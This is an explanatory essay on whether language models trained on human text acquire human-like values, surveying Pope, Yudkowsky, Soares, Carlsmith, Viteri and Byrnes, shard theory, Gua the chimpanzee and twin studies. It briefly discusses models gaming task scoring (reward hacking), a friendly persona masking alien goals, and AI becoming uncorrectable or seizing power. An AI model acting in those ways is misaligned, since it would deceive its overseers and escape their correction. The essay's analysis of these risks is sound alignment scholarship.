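# Whether language models and people learn their values from the same environment

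## The argument that AI trained on human text will have human-like values

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote. Some researchers infer that these systems will end up with values like those of people, much as a child who grows up in a society mostly comes to share its values. This inference is called the argument from human data, and it belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A value here means a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. Having a value is different from knowing what other people value, as when a good con man knows what his victim cares about without caring about it himself.

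Whether the argument is right matters to alignment researchers because the danger they discuss most is a system that is more capable than people, pursues goals people would not want, and can no longer be corrected. If training on human data also produces human-like values, that training already provides much of the protection against this danger. Otherwise, the pleasant manner of today's chatbots is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave.

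People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everybody on Earth. *IABIED Book Review*, a forum essay on the debate, quotes their thesis in full. Quintin Pope, who defends the likeness between AI training and human learning, put the chance of doom at around 5% in 2023, and in an essay with Nora Belrose he put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. They disagree about other things too, but the effect of human data on a model comes up repeatedly in their arguments.

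### How a language model is made

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next in a document. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token. The loss is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the loss slightly smaller. This process repeats across an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and conversations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in this way.

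This first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it gets, whether that is half a recipe or the start of a bitter forum argument. The training loss depends only on how well the model predicted the text, so a cruel sentence counts as much as a kind one.

In post-training, developers turn the base model into something people can use. They train it further on example answers, on judgments (by people or other models) about which of two answers is better, and on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems. Afterwards the model mostly produces the words of one character, or persona, which is the helpful assistant.

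Models learn from human text mainly in pretraining, so the argument from human data depends on pretraining having a lasting effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) questions the common assumption in alignment work that pretraining yields a capable but fairly neutral system and that later stages give it its values. Pretraining typically uses most of the computing power and data. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies they picked up in pretraining. If that finding holds generally, whatever tendencies a model picks up from the corpus may be hard to remove, which helps only if those tendencies are good.

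### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A learner's values come mainly from what it learns, not from its starting structure.
2. A model's training data is much the same environment as the one people learn from.
3. Learners with similar environments end up with similar values.

Therefore the values of AI systems will resemble human values.

Writers who find human data reassuring tend to defend one of the premises, or a cautious version of the conclusion, and readers supply the rest. Setting out the whole argument helps because the premises need quite different kinds of support.

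A person's starting structure is whatever development builds into the brain, including innate drives such as hunger or pleasure in being liked. A model's starting structure is its network design, nearly always a transformer, together with the rule that trains it. Pope argues that most of the difference between trained systems has to come from their data, because powerful learning processes are simple and general while data is complex. Engineers designed the transformer for language, and with almost no changes it also learned to recognise images, process audio and act in game environments. This flexibility is good evidence for Pope's view of abilities and concepts, but it does not settle whether values follow the same pattern.

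The second premise is plainly false if taken literally, since no language model has had a mother, gone hungry, or lost a friend by lying. A defender has to mean, more loosely, that text carries over the parts of human surroundings that form values. Pope gave one reason to think text and experience are comparable on the podcast AXRP in June 2023. He said that the brain learns largely by predicting its sensory signals, with some reinforcement on top, and that a language model learns by predicting a sensory environment made of text.

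The third premise is stronger than the first, though the two look similar. Even if values came entirely from experience, two learners with the same experience could form different values if they learned by different rules. For example, a chess player who wants to win the next tournament and a statistician who wants to forecast it will learn different habits from the full record of the last one. The premise also assumes that small differences in environment make only small differences in values, which might be true in some ranges and false in others.

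A looser reading of "much the same environment" makes the second premise easier to accept, but it also makes the third premise a stronger claim, since the third must then hold for environments that are similar only in that loose sense.

### How strong the conclusion is

"Resemble" is a vague word, and people who argue about human data are often defending and attacking different claims. The debate involves at least three.

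The strong conclusion is that AI will share human values. Even in a situation unlike anything in its training, an AI acting on its own judgment would favour roughly what people favour. The middle conclusion is that training on human data makes an AI's values closer to human values than they would otherwise have been. The weak conclusion is that human data only makes human concepts available to the AI. On this view, the model has something that functions as a concept of honesty, for example, and can use it to tell an honest answer from a dishonest one, but we can't infer from this which answer it will give when honesty has drawbacks.

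Matthew Barnett relies on little more than the weak conclusion. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that AI systems that do not share human preferences will probably still share our social and moral concepts, because developers will pretrain them on human data. He uses this to argue about how we should treat such systems rather than whether they will be safe, and he sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than people do.

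A language model surely starts out nearer to people than AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and it is hard to see where in it a concept of kindness would be. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of the online supplement to their book, but reply that it does not help much. They compare the problem to monkeys at typewriters trying to produce *Hamlet*. Asking for only the first act and correcting the typing errors would improve the monkeys' chances astronomically, but those chances would still be hopeless. They argue that caring about human things in exactly the right way is a similarly narrow target.

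The monkey comparison illustrates that claim but doesn't support it. It gives no reason to doubt that many different sets of values would be good enough, or that training selects values far less randomly than a monkey types. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith grants that a system which pursued its own long-term ends with enormous power would need exactly the right values, but he does not think anyone should be building that system. He argues that an AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses opportunities to seize power could have rather strange motives and still be safe, so the range of acceptable values is wider than Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

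Most of the disagreement is over whether the strong conclusion follows from the weak one. Belrose and Pope's essay, *AI is easy to control*, comes closest to arguing for the strong one. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical reply, quotes the essay's argument that a society's values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in the society understands and shares them and children pick them up within a few years. The essay adds that an AI that learns morality first will want to help keep itself moral as it grows more powerful. The reply grants that a capable AI will easily understand human values. It objects that gradient descent does not favor systems that adopt those values as goals, because systems with many other goals would score equally well in training.

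Soares made the same complaint more bluntly in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. He wrote that no one had disputed that AI will be able to work out what humans want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay. He said that he and Belrose had argued that human values are easy for a learner to connect to its decisions, easier than most other things it might base decisions on, and that an AI would therefore become aligned before it became capable of destroying civilisation. They had not argued that an AI would care about what humans want because it knew what they want.

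If Pope is right about ease, Soares's distinction between knowing and caring is still valid but matters much less. Neither offered a measurement in that exchange, though. The claim about order also has a weakness, because training on trillions of tokens gives a model ample time to learn an easy concept early and later replace it with a harder one that predicts the text slightly better.

Carlsmith draws a more modest conclusion from the order of learning. He notes that evolution could not have directed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. Language models, however, have to learn what helpfulness and honesty mean very early in their development. He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to structure their motives, but he allows that a system can know what the words mean without being motivated by them. This supports the middle conclusion, and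 the mere presence of the concepts doesn't seem to support a stronger one.

### Who holds what

Pope's claim about data is narrower than the full argument. In 2023, he held that the powerful AI systems people could build in the near future will be more similar to humans than one would expect from shared learning methods alone, because most of the data available for training them is human text, much of it from a single archive of web pages called Common Crawl. He claimed that the data is similar, not identical. He granted that humans' life experiences are "pretty diverse", and took this to mean that human minds differ from one another more than one would suppose. His claim is part of a larger argument about the space of possible minds, and it concerns minds in general, including but not limited to their values.

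Pope also sees room to improve on the present way of training. He is a leading proponent of shard theory, an account of how values form during a lifetime of learning, and on AXRP he recommended having AI form its values, as far as possible, by the process that forms them in people. He reasoned that nobody can list everything that matters in human values. Copying the process may reproduce features that nobody thought to specify, much as a painter who copies a picture by hand may reproduce the texture of the brushwork, even though a camera captures the details more exactly.

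Scott Viteri defends the first premise in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, training data and training procedure matter more than transistors, gradient descent or transformers. But he imagines raising the AI like a child, with a loving family and playmates, rather than training it on internet text, and he concedes that existing base models are "pretty alien". He therefore gives hardly any support to the second premise, and anyone who cites him for the view that internet text makes AI human-like has misread him.

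Viteri also expects values to converge because only certain values work. He suggests that if octopuses had invented the transformer, they would have had reasonably human values by then, because a civilisation must learn to cooperate on a huge scale before it can make computer chips. He is still concerned about AI, because he expects the pressure towards cooperation to act too slowly to make AI wise before it becomes smart. He sees the job of alignment researchers as something like being good parents.

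Yudkowsky and Soares reject the strong conclusion that AI trained on human text will have human-like values, whatever the data is like, because they think learning to predict people differs from becoming like them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they give the example of an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without getting drunk. Yudkowsky's earlier *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes the same point about human error. They think the friendly assistant is a mask over something unknown and not very human. The alignment researcher Owain Evans leans the other way. His current guess, according to a summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi, is that most sophisticated agency in models works through personas rather than a hidden alien agent underneath. He sees a possible exception in reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task, because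 the motive there may not belong fully to the assistant persona.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's innate drives and the safety of brain-like AI, disputes the first premise. He thinks people become sociable and kind mostly because of drives they are born with. In the comments on *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, he told Viteri that language models produce human-like output because they imitate human text, whereas humans produce it because they are humans. He has also written that if the most powerful future systems are trained much like the language models of 2023, he finds many of the optimistic arguments plausible, along with many of the pessimistic ones. But he expects those systems to be trained some other way, in which case he thinks evidence from language models would be worthless.

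Carlsmith takes a middle position. He observes that when current models misbehave, they mostly pursue goals a person can recognise, such as finishing the task or being helpful. He has not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of something truly strange. But he still thinks it quite plausible that researchers would find alien motives if they really understood how these systems make decisions.

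## What it means for two learners to have the same environment

The second premise of the argument from human data is that a model's training data is much the same environment as the one people learn from. This premise could mean three different things, depending on what counts as "the same environment."

In the loosest sense, two learners have the same environment if the same places, people and events surround them, whether or not they notice. A deaf girl and her hearing brother who grow up in one house have the same surroundings. Their input streams, meaning what reaches each learner, differ because he hears a good deal of talk and music that she doesn't. The strictest sense also requires the same training signal, which is the rule that turns a learner's inputs and actions into changes in the learner. Suppose two apprentices watch the same carpenter all day. One earns money for each good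 chair he makes, and the other earns money for guessing which tool the carpenter will pick up next. Their input streams are nearly the same, but after a year probably only the first can make a good chair.

A language model's literal surroundings are a data centre, so a defender of the premise that models and people share an environment has to mean the society that the text came from. Children and models do both learn from that society. But a family dog also lives in it and doesn't end up with human values. If sharing a society is enough for having the same environment, then the third premise, that learners with similar environments end up with similar values, is false.

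If the premise is about input streams, researchers can check it by comparing the tokens in a corpus with what a child sees, hears and feels. Similarity between the two streams is a matter of degree, and the more similar they are, the more believable the third premise becomes.

Under the strictest meaning, the third premise also requires that the penalty for a wrong guess about the next token change a model in roughly the way that pleasure, pain and surprise change a child. Pope defends something like this by remarking that the brain learns largely by prediction. If this defence succeeded, the third premise would be quite plausible. But much of a child's training signal comes from the child's own brain, which makes hunger hurt and company pleasant. That is part of the child's starting structure, and the first premise was that starting structure matters little. So no single meaning makes all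 three premises easy to accept.

### The rock and the camera

Byrnes argued in 2023, in the comments on Viteri's post *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, that an environment becomes training data only once somebody specifies how to turn situations into losses or rewards. Viteri had asked readers to imagine an AI whose training resembles a human childhood "in all of the relevant ways". Byrnes replied by imagining a rock that just sits there in a loving human family. He then replaced the rock with a language model, and could not see what raising it would consist of, since it has no body and takes no actions in the house.

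Viteri answered that he was talking about an AI, not a rock, and that the missing rule could be the ordinary next-token loss. This meets Byrnes's demand for a rule. Viteri thought bodies were probably irrelevant, since GPT-4 contains many human concepts and has never controlled a body. He also said that predicting a token is an action like any other.

To work out what the rule would do, Byrnes then replaced the child with a video camera and an AI that predicts what comes next in the recording. He agreed to leave out the body because a quadriplegic child can grow up perfectly well. When the mother says "How are" and presses a button, the AI finishes her sentence with "you doing, my sweet child?" It has learned to say what the mother would say, and nothing in the training pushes it to answer her as a child would.

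He made the same point about hunger. The AI would predict that other people say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry, but it would never say so to express its own hunger. If its builders gave it an internal hunger signal, it would soon learn to ignore it because the signal doesn't help predict the video.

### Prediction, reward and a hungry learner

Byrnes's claim about hunger is easy to check once the two training objectives are on paper. A next-token predictor with weights θ learns by reducing its expected log loss:

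*L*(θ) = E[ −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; θ) ]

The sum adds up the pretraining loss over the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on of a document, and E averages it over documents drawn from the training distribution. A reinforcement learner instead tries to increase its expected discounted reward:

*J*(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

The policy π is how the learner chooses an action *a*ₜ in a situation *s*ₜ. *R* gives the reward for that action in that situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is over whatever happens when the learner follows π.

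In pretraining, the documents exist before the model reads them, so its predictions do not change what it reads next. A reinforcement learner's actions, by contrast, help determine which situations it meets. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward function, *R*, which a programmer or evolution must supply before anyone can calculate *J*. Calculating the log loss requires no reward function, because the next item in the data stream is the right answer.

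Now take a record of one household in which somebody says "I'm hungry" at six o'clock on 90% of days. The learner also has its own hunger signal, which is on half the time and has no connection with the record. The best a predictor can do is to give the remark a probability of 0.9 every day. With natural logarithms, which give the loss in units called nats, its average loss is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325.

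The hunger signal cannot improve the prediction, because the remark is equally likely whether the signal is on or off. A predictor that gave the remark a probability of 0.95 on hungry days and 0.85 on other days would have an average loss of about 0.341. This is higher than the loss from ignoring the signal, so gradient descent would push the predictor back towards ignoring it.

A reward learner in the same house will learn to eat only when its hunger signal is on, because it gets +1 for eating when it is hungry and −0.2 for eating when it is not. Eating only when hungry earns an average of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 a day. Ignoring the signal and eating on 90% of days, the rate in the record, earns 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.36, and eating every day earns 0.4. One day's meal has no effect on the next in this example, so discounting shrinks all these totals by the same factor and doesn't change their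 order.

Both learners received the same record and the same hunger signal, so sharing an input stream was not enough to make them behave alike. But the example assumes the signal is unrelated to the record, and in a real family, people who eat together tend to get hungry together. Suppose somebody makes the remark on every day the signal is on and on 80% of the days it is off, which still averages 90%. Using the signal then lowers the predictor's best loss to about 0.250, so the predictor will use it. Byrnes's claim that the AI would ignore its hunger entirely is too strong for this case, though the AI would use its hunger only as evidence of what the family was about to say.

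A reward doesn't by itself make a learner care about its own hunger. If the second learner were rewarded for eating whenever the family mentioned hunger, it too would ignore its own stomach. Hunger mattered to it because of the specific reward values, +1 and −0.2, which came from outside the household record.

### How much the programmer has to put in

Viteri wanted his AI to act as well as observe. He proposed a loop in which the model receives text in a section of its prompt marked Observation and writes its own text in sections marked State and Action. The State is a summary the model carries forward. Training adjusts the weights so that the model would have predicted the new observation better from its last summary. He expected such a model to choose actions that made its environment more predictable, since gradient descent changes a model less when its losses are low.

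Another commenter asked why it would do that, and whether breaking its own sensors would be the most direct way to a predictable world. Byrnes agreed that next-token predictors do not work this way, and gave an example. In 99.9% of the training strings, an A is followed by a B and then ten random characters. In the rest, the A is followed by a run of Cs. A learner that chose its output to make later text easy to predict would say C after A, because everything after that is simple to predict. An ordinary next-token predictor will say B with 99.9% confidence. If it gave C that much confidence instead, its loss would be about 6.9 nats nearly every time.

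Viteri granted this for an ordinary predictor. He said his design was different because it kept actions apart from observations. He also said that its drift towards predictable surroundings was an empirical guess, and that his main claim didn't depend on it. This is a fair reply to the example with the strings, where the learner has no actions to choose. He didn't settle the worry about sensors, but he asked whether language models learn to break theirs. They have no sensors during pretraining, so they provide little evidence about that worry.

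Byrnes complained that Viteri kept adding to the learner's nature without noticing. He imagined a program that wanders at random around a family home looking for a chess set. If it finds one, it spends the next ten years playing against itself with AlphaZero's algorithm. Unlike a rock, this program can learn, but it would learn only which chess positions are good, even though it lived in the same house as a human child, with the same loving family.

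Viteri thought the chess program was less of an AI than GPT-4, but still one to some degree. It would fail in most environments, while GPT-4 could adapt to new ones with a little adjustment, as it did in Voyager, a system that learned to play Minecraft. Byrnes objected that this was circular because Viteri's idea of an AI already assumed something human-like. Viteri replied that human traits exist because they worked, so a definition of AI based only on adaptability could include many of them without naming any. But adaptability is very different from kindness. Byrnes pointed out that some sociopaths are highly competent, and that the brains of human children work without training on internet text, so there is more than one way to build an adaptable mind.

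He told Viteri that a human-like childhood requires the AI to do certain things, such as seeking out other children to play with. If programmers build in whatever makes it do these things, the AI has a lot of nature, as opposed to nurture. If they don't, he did not believe it would have a human-like childhood.

In an exchange he added to his essay, Viteri accepted that the programmer must put something in, since somebody had to think of gradient descent. But he held that the shaping can be "quite light-handed". The programmer designs the loop through which the AI interacts with its environment, and leaves the AI to learn its actions and values. He considered it more heavy-handed to use Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles, because it tries to specify what is right and wrong.

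Viteri is right that a short specification can leave nearly everything to learning. The hunger example supports him, since two numbers were enough to make a learner look after itself without anyone specifying when it should eat. But the learners differed only in those two numbers, so a lot can depend on a short specification, and the programmer still has to choose the right rule.

Asked for an example, Viteri described a "kindergarten phase" in which several language models exchange messages while each also trains on internet text. Each model has information that would help the others predict their text, and the others will stop talking to a model that is dishonest or wastes their time, so he expected them to end up communicating honestly and efficiently. Byrnes objected that children do not train on masses of internet text, and that most of the models' likeness to humans would come from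 imitating the people who wrote it. Viteri replied that the form of the data matters only insofar as it carries information about the world and other minds, and that blind people are no less intelligent for lacking sight. This is quite a strong point about input streams, but it doesn't apply to the training signal, since a blind child still gets hungry and enjoys company.

Near the end Byrnes asked about an AI that works exactly like a sociopath's brain, with a human-like body, a loving family and a place at the local school. He expected it to grow up a sociopath. Viteri agreed, adding that such an AI would not last long in the world but might last long enough to destroy humanity. He then revised his claim, proposing that there is some level of competence α at or above which nurture matters more than nature for every agent, with "matters more" still to be defined. This is weaker than the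 claim in his essay's title, and it is hard to test until someone specifies α. It also gives no assurance about systems below α, which Viteri himself thinks could be dangerous well before they become wise.

### Upbringing needs something to work on

In his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warned against plans to raise an AI like a child. The name comes from a television episode he had heard about, in which a starship captain captures an alien ship that can pass through solid matter. He pries a lever off its bridge and installs it on his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to give an AI kindly parents make the captain's mistake of taking a lever without the machinery it controls. The parents' words and actions are the levers, and the machinery is inside the child. People overlook the machinery because it is always there, whereas upbringing varies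 from child to child.

Yudkowsky supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and trigger the growth. An observer who sees only the cold and then the fur might attribute the coat entirely to the weather. Yudkowsky argues that absorbing a culture also takes a lot of inborn structure, which is why raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college wouldn't work.

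Children also change the language they take in. Those who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a true language with a grammar that the mixture lacked. Byrnes gave Viteri a more extreme case, Nicaraguan Sign Language, which he said was created by people who had never been exposed to any language. He doubted that transformers with random starting weights could do the same without ever receiving human language, though neither he nor Viteri could point to an experiment. Viteri thought they might if they first trained on problems that are hard to solve and easy to check, such as finding the zeros of polynomials, and could then send each other messages.

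The lever comparison is a good objection to relying on the same surroundings, but it is weaker against today's models than it was against the AI of 2008. Yudkowsky was partly thinking of programmers who would have to write each human-like response line by line, whereas a general learning method can acquire many conditional responses without anyone designing each one separately. A language model trained on enough dialogue will answer a kind message differently from a cruel one, though no programmer wrote a rule for either. It may simply have learned how people respond to kindness, which would leave open whether kind treatment during training makes the model itself kinder.

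There has been a similar dispute over shard theory, the account of value formation that Pope defends. A critic claimed that a dog with all of a human's experiences would still end up with quite different values, so brain structure must matter. A defender replied that the case hardly makes sense, because having a human's experiences includes having human hands and no tail, and a dog's brain in a human body would also experience running a body it was badly suited to. On this view, people have no interest in tail-chasing because they have never had tails.

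The critic then asked about a person with an implanted dog's brain, and the defender agreed that the values would differ. A dog's brain would presumably find different smells and tastes rewarding. It would also lack some abilities, so the person might never learn to read and would then never value reading. The defender's claim that values depend little on architecture applied only where abilities and reward signals were the same, as with two kinds of neural network that learn from the same data in the same order. So the two sides disagreed less than it had seemed. A child and a language model have different reward signals, so shard theory, on this defender's account, does not predict that they will have the same values.

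Two American psychologists tried a real experiment of this kind with a chimpanzee. Benjamin and Bruce (1982), in *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin*, guess that one of them, Winthrop Kellogg, got the idea from reports of two girls in India who had supposedly lived with wolves. Other psychologists thought the girls had been born with low intelligence. Kellogg thought they had probably been normal and had learned to be wild because they needed to in those surroundings. He couldn't decently put a child among animals to test this, so he put the chimpanzee among people. He insisted that nobody treat it as a pet by feeding it from a dish on the floor or scratching it behind the ears.

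In June 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a female chimpanzee seven and a half months old, to live with their ten-month-old son Donald. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could. *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) reports that by the end Donald responded correctly to 68 spoken phrases and Gua to 58. Gua answered questions like "Do you want some orange?" with her food bark. At about 14 months Donald began to answer them by imitating her bark, and he did it more promptly than she did.

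Living in the same house made the boy and the ape alike in many ways, in at least one case by making the boy more like the ape. The Kelloggs also listed differences that they thought would have appeared in almost any healthy environment. Gua bit and chewed more than the boy, paid attention for shorter periods, explored and handled things less, and was worse at articulating sounds and at imitation. The difference in imitation matters a good deal here because imitation is one of the ways a child learns from a family, and Gua did less of it in the same family.

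A nine-month comparison of one ape and one boy is weak evidence. Gua had already spent more than seven months with her mother, chimpanzees mature faster than children, and the Kelloggs recorded behaviour rather than values. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* notes that raising apes in human homes makes their learning histories more like those of people only to varying extents. *Babe & Ape*, Time's report on the book, concluded that Gua behaved like a child wherever her body and brain allowed it. Supporters and critics of the first premise could both accept that conclusion, since it leaves open how much her body and brain allowed.

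A language model is far less like a child than the chimpanzee Gua was, yet models write fluent prose and Gua never got beyond barks and cries. A learner that starts out less like a child therefore doesn't necessarily take in less. Similarity of starting structure evidently matters more for learning some things than others, and a model's fluency doesn't show how much it matters for learning values.

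In the chat published as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took "the same environment" in its strictest sense. He asked Yudkowsky whether an engineer could build a network with the size and structural parameters of a brain, feed it the same training data, and get the same result. Alexander thought so, perhaps by definition, but Yudkowsky thought the answer was obviously no. He had taken the question to be about running gradient descent on what a person sees in a lifetime, and he said that such a dataset "ain't even formatted right for gradient descent". If the structural parameters include the brain's way of learning and its sources of reward, Alexander's answer is nearly true by definition. Otherwise, Yudkowsky is making Byrnes's point that inputs are not yet training data.

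Alexander and Yudkowsky also discussed a child whose parents punish him for stealing. He could learn never to steal, or only to avoid getting caught. If his parents catch him every time, both rules lead to the same punishments, so the punishments alone can't determine which one he learns. Alexander suggested that a five-year-old is too clumsy to steal unseen, so he settles on "never steal" and doesn't revisit the rule when he is older. Yudkowsky thought that inborn machinery for dealing with cheating determines which rule the child learns, and pointed out that people solve a certain logic puzzle more easily when it is about catching cheats. If Alexander is right, an AI with a similar history of punishment might acquire a real aversion to stealing, but on Yudkowsky's account it would also need the machinery.

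## How far human values come from upbringing

Alexander and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the child who steals is relevant to the first premise of the argument from human data, that values come mainly from learning. If people's values depend heavily on inborn drives, a model without those drives can't acquire human values the way a child does, although it might still acquire them in another way, such as imitation.

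### Shard theory

The most detailed case for learning is shard theory, which Pope set out in 2022 with Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They assume that most of the brain's circuits start out roughly random and learn from scratch, that the brain trains itself to predict its next sensory input, and that it also does reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to a reward. Genes build the circuits that deliver the reward, and Pope and Turner consider those circuits crude.

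Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who gets some juice. Sugar on the tongue triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the sip, such as the impulse to reach for a juice pouch in front of the baby. At first this helps only when the pouch is in view. Once the baby's predictions improve, it knows that a pouch it has crawled past is still there, and turning back for it also earns a reward. After many such events, the child has a lasting tendency to favour plans that end in juice when juice seems to be available. Pope and Turner call this tendency a shard, and they think human values are made of shards.

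CHAI's short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), applies the theory to friendship in the same way. In its example, a person feels rewarded when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke, and the person gradually comes to value friendship.

On this account, the child ends up wanting juice rather than reward. An adult can therefore turn down a drug that would produce an enormous reward, because her existing shards lead her to judge taking it by its effects on her children and her work. The theory also predicts that values depend on the situation. A man may be generous at home and mean in business because the two settings activate different shards.

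*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make learning less local than the theory suggests. For example, someone who reads about conditions on a pig farm may give up bacon that evening without ever having had a bad experience eating it. A defender could reply that the change comes from an older shard, concern for animals, combined with better information. That is reasonable, but if older shards can always explain a sudden change of values, the theory is hard to test.

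### What genes can specify

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays, also argues that the genome has no direct access to learned values. To wire in a fear of death, for example, genes would have to connect the neurons that represent death to the circuits that produce fear. But each brain learns its own concept of death, and nothing guarantees that the concept ends up in the same neurons in any two people. Byrnes accepts this argument. He says the genome can't have instructions to connect, say, neurons 89642 and 976387 to the fear circuits, since young children have no concept of death and some cultures might have two. He also doubts that people are born afraid of death.

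Genes can still influence what an animal learns by making it respond to certain sensory cues. Pope's example is imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to whatever has certain visual features. This is usually its parent, but the circuit is imprecise enough that birds sometimes imprint on people. The genes supply only a rough cue, which is good enough in the bird's usual surroundings. One commenter noted that such cues might trigger rewards, as shard theory supposes, or might pick out a learned concept that the brain then uses directly to make decisions. Evolution could have used both methods, and the second would give genes closer control over values.

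Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought the argument from inaccessibility would also rule out organs that the genome does build. The genome can't inspect a finished heart or spine, yet it builds both, because natural selection keeps the genetic variants that happen to build better ones. Pope replied that he was describing a constraint on how genes work, much as chemistry constrains what can happen inside a cell. He accepted that genes affect values and wanted to know how. His reply addresses the comparison to hearts, since a heart grows in the same place in everybody and a learned concept may not. But a constraint on how genes affect values tells us little about how much they affect them.

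More broadly, Miller complained that shard theory is close to a blank-slate view, in which the mind starts out nearly empty. He allowed that no serious version is completely blank, since even the most radical behaviourists agreed that babies find sugar rewarding. Pope was surprised by this description of his theory. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in any given trait, including values, and he thought the theory ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. In shard theory, genes set the reward circuits, and the circuits influence which shards form.

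Byrnes defended a similar view with a list of things he might like, including a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and 5,000 others. Nobody thinks there is a gene for each one. Genes that affect taste probably help explain why he would like the chocolate, and a first kiss on the riverbank might help explain the river. He guesses that describing the inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

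If that guess is right, most of the detail in a person's values comes from experience, which is one way to read the first premise. The inborn part could still matter a lot, as in the example of the hungry learner's two reward numbers.

It is also hard to divide values into an inborn part and a learned part. Miller cites the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who pointed out that genes can leave out anything the environment reliably supplies. Genes needn't specify all of a child's understanding of space and cause, because every child will meet solid objects that fall when dropped. So learning may complete an inborn design, and a learner without that design could get much less out of the same experiences.

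### Twin studies of values

Miller's main evidence comes from twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

To put a number on this, researchers divide the differences between people into three parts. The heritability, *h*², is the share that goes with genetic differences. The shared environment, *c*², is the share that comes from whatever makes twins in one home alike apart from their genes. Everything else, including errors of measurement, goes into a remainder, *e*². If *r*MZ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

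*r*MZ = *h*² + *c*²

*r*DZ = ½*h*² + *c*²

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves half of *h*², and the rest follows:

*h*² = 2(*r*MZ − *r*DZ)

*c*² = 2*r*DZ − *r*MZ

*e*² = 1 − *r*MZ

Suppose the correlations are 0.40 for identical twins and 0.22 for fraternal twins. Then genes account for 36% of the differences between people (*h*² = 2 × (0.40 − 0.22) = 0.36), the shared home for 4% (*c*² = 2 × 0.22 − 0.40 = 0.04), and other influences for 60% (*e*² = 1 − 0.40 = 0.60).

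Those two correlations are real results for conformity from Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, which compared identical twins with fraternal twins of the same sex. They studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. The children read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it important always to be polite, and rated how much each person was like them.

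The formulas give only rough estimates with samples this small. With 138 identical pairs and 132 same-sex fraternal pairs, the standard error of the 0.36 is about 0.22, so the true figure could be close to zero or well above one half. For benevolence, or caring for the people around you, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.17. The formulas then give a heritability of 0.66 and a shared environment of −0.16, which is impossible. Either chance distorted the correlations or some genes work in combination, which makes identical twins more than twice as alike as fraternal ones.

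Kandler and colleagues therefore fitted a fuller model that also used opposite-sex twins and the twins' parents. Averaged over eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between people, environmental influence from parents for 1%, other influences that twins share for 7%, and influences they don't share for 65%. A further 1% came from the correlation between the genes parents pass on and the home they provide. After a correction for unreliable answers, the genetic share was 37% and the parental share was still 1%. Heritability ranged from zero for security to 47% for achievement.

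A smaller study of younger children found similar results, except for openness to change. Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, asked 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins to sort cartoons of a child's actions, such as helping others, by how important each was to them. Genes accounted for 29% of the differences in concern for others, 47% of those in the pursuit of power and achievement, and 31% of those in attachment to tradition and security. They accounted for none of the differences in openness to change, where the shared environment accounted for 19%.

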